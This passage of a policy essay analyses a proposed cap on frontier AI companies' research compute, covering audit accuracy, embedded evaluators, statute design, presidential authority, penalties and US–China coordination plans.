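On the first reading, the cap would still have most of its intended effect. For Larsen and Dean's example company, whose fleet grows fourfold a year, a true share of 21% would cancel about 10 months of growth in research compute instead of 13. But an error of 6 points would weaken a stricter cap much more, because a company limited to 5% could be using 11%, more than twice its allowance.

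A regulator could allow for the error by setting a lower limit on the reported figure. To be confident that no company actually exceeded 15%, it would have to set that limit at 9%. Honest companies would then lose 40% of their research allowance because others might cheat, which would give them good reason to support better audits.

Larsen and Dean favour a cap, and the 6% is their estimate of what a procedure could achieve. A trial at a willing company would be better evidence, especially if a separate team tried to mislead the auditors and then revealed what the auditors had missed.

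### The evaluators already inside

Some of the people who might do this work are already inside Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work there with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its reports. Mowshowitz lists embedded evaluators among the five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November.

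METR's assessment of how far AI has accelerated Anthropic's research gives the best picture so far of what an independent audit inside an AI company involves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, benchmarks and AI usage. Auditors of compute allocation would need some of the same data and interviews, but they would also have to account for every chip and repeat the work for every report.

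METR had deep access, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so extensively, which gave it considerable control over what the public could learn. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely.

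METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it used neither its veto nor its right to redact.

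OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. A request to delay is weaker than a veto, but it could matter for a cap. If a company reports every two weeks, a one-month delay would hold back the results for two reporting periods.

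These arrangements are useful practice for a compute audit, but the evaluators mostly assess what models can do, how they behave and whether safeguards work. Anthropic gives compute as an example of information that is too commercially sensitive to publish, and a right to redact any non-public information would let a company withhold the share of its compute used for research. Under a binding cap, the auditor would need to send the regulator the full findings, including anything the company removed from the public version.

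A compute audit would in some ways be easier than the work these evaluators do now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them, because AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone can confirm or refute. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A statement that a company used 15% of its compute for capability research is much closer to something an auditor can check. There would still be disputes over what counts as capability research, but the auditor would not have to predict whether a new model might escape human control.

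### Independence and penalties

An auditor with full access can still be too close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants face stricter rules, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

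Auditors can also depend on AI companies for money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of research acceleration, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm that is also providing embedded evaluators, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes questions about the independence of the whole field.

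Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the comparison with banking that Amodei uses to support embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees because the government requires it, and the threat of heavy fines backs them up. Karpf argues that without that threat, the industry ends up capturing its monitors. Karpf instead compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

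Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent on ordinary salaries. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job at the company. If evaluators earned as much as the employees, the money would have to come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf therefore expects evaluators either to leave for jobs in the industry or to be outmatched by it.

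The objection that companies will capture their auditors is strongest against voluntary evaluation. METR has contradicted Anthropic in print, which suggests that capture is not inevitable, but the disagreement had little consequence for Anthropic. An auditor who found that a company had exceeded a cap might force it to stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and would face much greater pressure.

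Larsen and Dean accept part of Karpf's point. They want companies to report their compute through a channel with penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Penalties would not address the pay gap or friendships, but a government could do so by paying auditors from a levy on the whole industry, rotating them between companies, and making them wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. It could also give them a legal right of access, so a company could not send them away after a bad report.

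## Making a cap legally binding

Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access voluntarily and could withdraw it. A binding cap needs a law, which in the United States almost certainly means a new statute, because presidents' existing emergency powers are poorly suited to limiting research.

### What a statute would contain

The table lists what Congress would have to settle. The rules in the last column are only examples.

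| Provision | Question to settle | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which companies must comply? | Frontier developers with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents |
| Compute | What counts towards the total? | All working AI chips the company uses, owned or rented, in any country |
| Cap | How high is it, and who may change it? | 15%, which an agency may move between 5% and 20% |
| Reports | What must companies disclose? | Compute by purpose every two weeks, signed by the chief executive |
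| Inspection | What may auditors see? | Logs, sites, staff and suppliers' records |
| Penalties | What happens to violators? | Large fines, suspension of research, and prison for knowingly false reports |
| Appeals | Who settles disputes? | A court, within 30 days |
| Expiry | When does the law end? | After five years, unless Congress renews it |

Bills in Congress often define their coverage by the scale of a model's training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). Senate bill S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary on Congress Docket.

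A company could do a great deal of research without training anything that large, so total computing capacity is a better test for a research cap. A bill in an earlier U.S. Congress set the threshold for a covered data centre at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit speed Epoch AI uses. If the same threshold applied to a company's total capacity, it would easily cover the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates and exempt nearly every startup and university.

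Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary may propose a different definition of the systems the bill covers, but Congress has to approve the change. The European Commission can adjust the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act on its own, unless the European Parliament or member states object. Congress may be too slow for a field that changes every few months, while an agency acting alone would be an easier target for lobbyists. Letting an agency move the cap within a range that Congress sets is a reasonable compromise.

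Companies need a quick way to challenge an auditor's decision. But if an appeal suspended the cap, a company could appeal whenever it had a large training run ready. The law could instead keep the cap in force during the appeal and give the company extra research compute later if it won.

An expiry date makes Congress review the cap, but the cap could lapse if Congress doesn't renew it in time. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. If a research cap lapsed in the same way, companies could start training runs they had been preparing for months.

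### Splitting, outsourcing and moving abroad

Suppose a developer with 160,000 H100-equivalents splits into four firms with 40,000 each. All four fall below the threshold of 50,000, though together they can do as much research as before. The usual remedy is to count firms under common control as one, as California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does when it measures a developer's revenue. A cap should also count separately owned firms as one if they share unpublished models or research results, since they could divide up the work in the same way.

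Under a percentage cap, counting related firms together could also raise a developer's allowance, for instance if Google's 15% were measured against all the chips Google owns. The law should therefore count research compute used anywhere in the corporate group, but exclude chips unrelated to the developer's AI work from the total used to calculate the percentage.

If a company hires a contractor to run experiments, the law can count the compute toward that company's cap and require the contract to give auditors access. For rented chips, cloud providers would report their largest AI customers, so that the regulator could compare their figures with the developers'.

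Congress can regulate American companies' conduct abroad if the statute clearly says so. US sanctions on Cuba and Iran already bind foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control. Inspection is harder, because the host country may refuse to admit auditors. The statute could count any chips the auditors cannot inspect as research chips. To discourage a company from moving its headquarters abroad, the law could also cover any frontier developer that sells to American customers.

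### Could the president impose a cap now?

In August the AI Futures Project claimed that the US government could already require companies to pace AI development "with essentially no further preparation". It conceded that some of its proposals, and an agency with the power to compel audits, might need Congress to act. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that President Trump has also said existing laws can rein in AI, though experts warn that nobody has tested them on frontier models. Whether a president could act alone depends mainly on two statutes.

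The central section of the **Defense Production Act**, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as necessary to promote the national defence. Data centres are facilities, and computing time is arguably a service. A president could therefore try to order a frontier company to allocate 85% of its compute to customers and safety research, on the grounds that uncontrolled AI threatens the country.

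The main objection is that Congress wrote the Act to increase industrial output. A commentator in Lawfare argues that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories are poorly suited to a dispute over AI safeguards. The Act also lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to defence, and defence needs cannot be met in any other way without serious disruption. AI chips may be scarce, but a research cap would not supply more of them to the armed forces. The government could reply that telling a few companies how to use their own chips is not general distribution.

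The government could also use its priority power to order so much computing time that little was left for capability research, but it would have to pay for that time. Larsen and Dean's example company moves 46% of its compute to other uses. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, buying the same share of its compute would cost about $4.5 billion a quarter.

An order could come quickly, because the Act requires agencies to have formal rules for using these powers but not to write a new rule for each order. In March 2020, Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 and five days later authorised the health secretary to allocate medical supplies nationwide. That is a precedent for acting quickly, though the aim was to supply hospitals rather than to restrict an industry.

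The Act may not last. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put an extension into a stopgap spending bill, which became law and runs until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A pending bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would renew the Act for five years but limit control of general civilian distribution to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. If a court put a research cap in that category, the cap would end after about 18 months, but a 15% cap might need nearly two years to delay AI by one year.

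The Act is a better basis for requiring reports. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training activities and safety tests, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that it lets the government demand a model for vetting, since its information-gathering powers are mainly for examining companies' books, records and property. Compute logs resemble business records much more than a model does, so a president could probably demand compute reports even without the power to cap compute.

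The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate economic transactions in response to a foreign threat. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the threat must originate mainly outside the United States, and the president must declare a national emergency. The powers cover only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

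These conditions are a serious problem for a research cap, because the danger its advocates describe comes largely from American companies working in the United States. A president could cite Chinese theft of algorithms as the foreign threat and foreign investors as the foreign interest. Ball and Frazier, writing about mandatory vetting of models, expect courts to reject such a stretched reading.

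In *Learning Resources*, six of the nine justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax. That reasoning does not rule out a cap, which is not a tax. However, after this ruling a president could hardly use IEEPA to impose felipecalerof's proposed tax on research compute.

Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it is not a holding of the Court. But the three dissenters wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, and that exemption might not cover limits on American companies' research at home. All six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA's history counted against the tariffs,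 because no president had read it to allow tariffs before. Opponents of a cap could make the same argument, because presidents have not used either law to ration private research.

**Export controls.** The government has already restricted frontier models without a new statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls these steps licensing in all but name. It argues that Congress should require disclosure and court review of any such restriction, because a president could use the power against political enemies. These measures restricted who could use the models, not how much compute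 the companies used for research.

The AI Futures Project's claim is therefore right about Congress but doubtful about a president acting alone. A president could probably slow companies for a while through orders and pressure. Even an unlawful order might last for months, since the government collected its IEEPA tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled. But a judge could also block a cap within days. A cap that lasted for years and came with compulsory audits would need legislation. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about a system for tracking and licensing frontier models.

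### Constitutional objections

Companies could challenge a statute too. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a company could argue that a cap takes the value of chips it bought for research. This argument seems weak as long as the company can earn money by using the chips to serve customers. It would be stronger against a rule that left the chips idle or gave them to someone else.

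The Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before facing a penalty. A cap statute could let a company challenge an inspection demand before a judge within a day or two and forbid it to alter its records in the meantime.

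Trade secrets can also count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets after promising to keep them confidential. Requiring confidential reports to an auditor is therefore fairly safe from compensation claims, while the AI Futures Project's plan to make companies publish their safety research is more open to them. But the Court found no taking where Monsanto had submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure, so companies would have a weaker case against a publication rule that covered only future research.

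### What current laws and bills do

No AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union limits research compute. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws in the table.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | What a cap could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks; report critical incidents within 15 days | Whistleblower protections |
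| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks; report critical incidents within 72 hours | A short reporting deadline |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Compulsory audits |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Compute records and fines that rise with revenue |

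The EU AI Act exempts most research and development before a model reaches the market, which is the work that a cap would restrict.

A state could try to pass its own cap, and the AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals. But companies could move their research elsewhere, and Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and withhold funding. The Center for American Progress argues that only Congress can override state law, so the order alone would not cancel a state cap.

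No legislature appears to be considering a bill that limits research compute. The closest bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The pause would stop much capability research, but the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not include a compute cap to follow it.

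Other bills deal with different parts of the problem:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the means to throttle or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.
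- **The FRONTIER Act** could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
- **A data centre moratorium**, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts AI safeguards. It would slow the supply of compute but let companies use as much of it as they liked for research.

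### Making cheating unprofitable

If a company cares only about money and keeps what it gains from cheating, a fine deters it only when

chance of detection × fine > gain.

With a 50% chance of detection and a gain of $2 billion, the fine must exceed $4 billion. A regulator can make do with a smaller fine if it also takes away the gain, for instance by making the company delete the model it trained. The fine then has to exceed

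gain × (1 − chance of detection) / chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the company keeps the $2 billion gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $18 billion |
| 25% | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 90% | $2.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

In practice a regulator could recover only part of the gain, because researchers would remember what they had learned.

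Existing fines are far too small to offset the $2 billion gain from a violation. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $4 billion. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation, which makes the expected penalty $500,000. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day, which would take 200 days to reach $4 billion.

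The gain could also be much larger than $2 billion. Suppose executives believe that cheating would raise their chance of winning a $1 trillion market by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is $100 billion, so with a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion to deter cheating. Few companies could pay that, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing it adds little deterrence. Sanders and Casar would go as far as a "corporate death penalty", but officials may hesitate to destroy a major AI company. If there is a 50% chance that they detect cheating and only a 20% chance that they then impose the penalty, the company faces a 10% chance of punishment.

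Suspending a company's capability research is a more natural penalty, because it takes away the time the company gained. If cheating puts a company two months ahead and the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss from a suspension of more than four months exceeds the gain, provided the company values each month equally. Customers could keep using existing models. The government might still be reluctant to suspend the leading American developer for fear of helping China.

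Denying a company chips would have a longer effect. If its fleet would otherwise grow fourfold in a year, a six-month ban on new chips would leave it with half the fleet it would have had by the end of the ban. Confiscating existing chips is harder, especially when they belong to a cloud company that did nothing wrong. The president could not use the Defense Production Act for this, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

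Personal liability affects the people who decide whether to cheat, while a fine falls mainly on shareholders. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar propose the same maximum for violating their pause. Prison would suit executives who sign reports they know to be false or who hide a cluster. It would be a poor remedy for honest disputes over whether a particular evaluation counts as capability research, where the regulator could instead deduct the extra compute from the company's next allowance.

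## One country or several

An American cap would bind American companies and perhaps any developer that sells to American customers, but not a Chinese company that served the rest of the world. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

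### The case against going first

Suppose a cap slows American companies but not Chinese ones, and the Chinese companies catch up after some months. If Washington then drops the cap, it has given up its lead for a short delay. If it keeps the cap, Chinese companies that American auditors cannot inspect still build dangerous AI, a little later than it would have arrived without the cap.

Many opponents of a pause think that outcome would be worse than losing a commercial race. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power among nations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

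The advocates' own forecasts strengthen the objection. If automated research can produce years of progress in months, the first country to automate research might pull far ahead, and a rival that lifted its cap a few months later might never catch up.

Advocates reply that a lead is valuable partly because it gives a country time to slow down. The AI Futures Project would have the United States use that time for safety work and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This requires American officials to know how advanced China's AI is, which is hard if its best models are secret.

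The United States would also have more chips to restart with. In the project's scenario for an international deal, it holds 80% of the world's AI compute just before the deal and China holds 8%. If every American company put 15% of its compute into capability research and every Chinese company put in 66%, the American total would still be more than twice the Chinese total (12% of the world's compute against 5.3%). These shares come from a scenario, and no single American company would have the whole American total, but the United States would not be short of research compute under a cap.

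Another reply is that racing ahead could let China steal the most capable models soon after their developers finish them, because American AI companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. The project thinks that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security might even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman. But a cap does not improve security by itself. A company that sold the freed compute to customers and left its security unchanged would lose ground to its rivals and be no better protected against theft.

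China might also choose to restrain its own companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that China's AI regulations, which include compulsory registration and testing of models, are the most extensive in the world and did not dramatically slow innovation. This record shows that China can regulate AI companies, but not that it would accept a rule designed to slow them.

### How long a lead lasts

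In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China in raw capabilities. It thought China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause would gain around six months. Both groups favour slowing AI down, but a short lead is a problem for anyone who wants one country to do it alone. More recent statements are less precise. In December, Lifland wrote only that the lead was far shorter than the many years that safety would require.

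If the leader is six months ahead, measured in progress at the normal pace, it can run at half speed for twelve months before a rival that keeps to the normal pace catches up. A 15% cap would roughly halve the leader's speed at first. Each month the leader makes half a month's progress and the rival makes a full month's, so the lead shrinks by half a month.

By then the leader has delayed its own AI by six months. If it had stopped completely, the rival would have caught up in six months, and the delay would also have been six months. A stricter limit uses up the lead faster but does not lengthen the delay.

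The answer changes if the rival depends on the leader. Let *c* be the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying, and suppose that this share slows down in step with the leader. If the leader works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed and starts with a lead of *L* months, the rival catches up after

L / [(1 − c) × (1 − s)] months,

and the leader's AI has by then been delayed by L / (1 − c) months. The table uses a lead of six months.

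| Share of rival's progress that depends on the leader | Catch-up time if the leader works at half speed | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Delay gained before the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 75% | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 100% | Never | Never | No limit |

The AI Futures Project's two estimates are consistent if between a third and two thirds of China's progress comes from American work. The United States could then gain about a year of delay, which is also the most the project expects from acting alone.

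The table probably overstates how long the leader would stay ahead, because a rival that is behind can keep copying what the leader has already built. If the 50% rival copied at the old pace for the first six months, it would catch up with a half-speed leader after 18 months instead of 24. Even a rival that only copied would narrow the gap from six months of normal progress to three before it had to slow down too.

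### How much China copies

The most discussed form of copying is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the Center for American Progress, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, and the government issued a warning about distillation in September.

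There is little evidence of how much the alleged copying helped. The essay *America First*, which suggests that slowing American models might slow Chinese ones without any treaty, acknowledges that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also points out that training on American outputs does not explain everything Kimi K3 can do, and that Chinese researchers invented several techniques that American companies now use. It calls for measuring what proportion of each foreign release derives from American models, which is the *c* in the formula above.

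Copying takes other forms too. In 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American companies. Chinese companies can also learn some lessons without spying, since anyone could see that Anthropic's bet on coding agents was paying off. He concludes that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argued in 2025 that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or were stolen.

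A cap on research compute would reduce some parts of this flow more than others. There would be fewer new algorithms to steal and fewer new models to distil. But the cap would also shift compute towards serving customers, and a company can distil a model by posing as a customer. The cap would therefore need to come with better screening of accounts.

China may also become less dependent on American discoveries during a long American slowdown, because researchers who now copy them could run more experiments of their own. The share of China's past progress that came from copying is therefore a rough upper bound on how much such a slowdown would hold it back.

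### Plan S: stop and stay stopped

If a country acting alone can gain about a year at best, a longer delay requires other countries to take part. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, often called Plan S, is the stricter of the two most detailed designs. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, possibly for decades.

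It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. People could keep using existing AI models, but the limit on new training is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 35% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would take nearly three years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly complete a forbidden run. It could, however, perform 10²² operations in ten or eleven days.

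The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10²² operations could match one of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the monitoring threshold would be useless. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful.

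Each major power would be assured that the other was not building superintelligence in secret. Smaller countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure, and those that refused could face sanctions. For countries outside the agreement, the coalition would start with export controls on chips and the machines that make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the project.

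The coalition could not ignore outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They also concede that under the agreement the United States would lose its technological lead and could leak secrets to inspectors, and that the agreement currently has no political support. Because the data centres would remain, a country that withdrew could resume quickly.

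The design concentrates on training, and may now be out of date in that respect. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate its own development, an agreement must also control how countries run models. By November 2026 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, so a version written now would probably need limits on internal inference, which a cap on research compute already covers.

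### Plan A: go slowly together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an alternative called Plan A, a story about what the project thinks governments should do. In the story, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China pause training while they negotiate, then continue slowly under joint supervision.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement under which both governments control the supply of new chips and locate the old ones, of which the project thinks they could find 98.5%. They move the chips to data centres that each side can audit. Both countries limit AI capabilities to a shared ceiling, which they raise at the same rate. Companies must publish their algorithms but not their trained models.

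| | Plan S | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Short pause, then a rising limit on capability |
| Research on better algorithms | Ban on work leading to superintelligence | Compulsory publication; bans by negotiation |
| Data centres | Monitored, mostly at home | Audited, with new ones in reach of the rival |
| Last resort | Disrupt the offender's project | Destroy each other's new data centres |
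| Intended length | Possibly decades | Until about 2040 |

The deal's most unusual term is "mutually assured compute destruction". America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in Canada. New chips would also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new chips without bombing its territory. This is meant to stop either country from suddenly racing ahead with chips it accumulated during the slowdown.

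China has an incentive to take part because it is behind. In the scenario, it prefers an enforced tie to losing and shares some of the American fear of uncontrolled AI. Other countries would get data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but little say. Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and considers their participation helpful but not strictly necessary.

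Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, doubts that a country would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to strike back. Under Plan A, that expectation discourages a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race.

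The balance of chips makes this choice worse for China. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, including the compute in exposed data centres. Each country would also keep some older chips in storage, roughly in proportion to today's American lead. If both countries destroyed each other's exposed data centres, China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States. Davidson adds that the threat is harder to organise with three powers, because the United States might have to rely on China to destroy European data centres within China's reach.

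Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and says they should be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff dispute. Governments would use ordinary diplomatic pressure for lesser violations. He also accepts that a country might not dare to destroy data centres over a violation that looked only moderately dangerous, but he argues that several years of slower, more open development would still leave the world better off than it is now. This argument is persuasive if a failed deal leaves things no worse than before, but Davidson argues that the stored chips could make the resulting race much faster.

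In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that exposed data centres might tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo would let other countries volunteer and thinks several would, for money and influence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no real procedure for deciding which research to ban. In the scenario, the outcome depends on a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power.

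The project's estimates suggest that politics is a bigger danger to Plan A than hidden chips. Kokotajlo says the project's members put the chance of governments adopting something like the plan at 5 to 20%. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives about a 50% chance that such a deal, if adopted, would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040, and around a 10% chance that a covert project would reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI undetected by then.

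The choice between the plans depends partly on how long a treaty can last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's view that Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and the race would then resume. Plan A uses the time to build more capable AI that can help with safety research. Plan S is the better choice if that AI is dangerous, or if Plan S would have lasted.

### Where the two governments stand

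Neither government has agreed to anything like these plans. Before the first of the autumn summits, Chinese state television set two conditions for talks, which the Center for American Progress reproduces: the sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies.

Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

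Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

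Bessent then announced a more specific understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. It would not affect how much compute a company uses for research.

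Xi's language is closer to what advocates of a treaty want, but a trailing country gives up little by calling for human control. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously yet and believe time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal if they come to fear losing control of AI, or if they realise they will not catch up.

That second motive is a problem for a national cap, because the more an American slowdown lets China catch up, the less reason China has to settle for parity.

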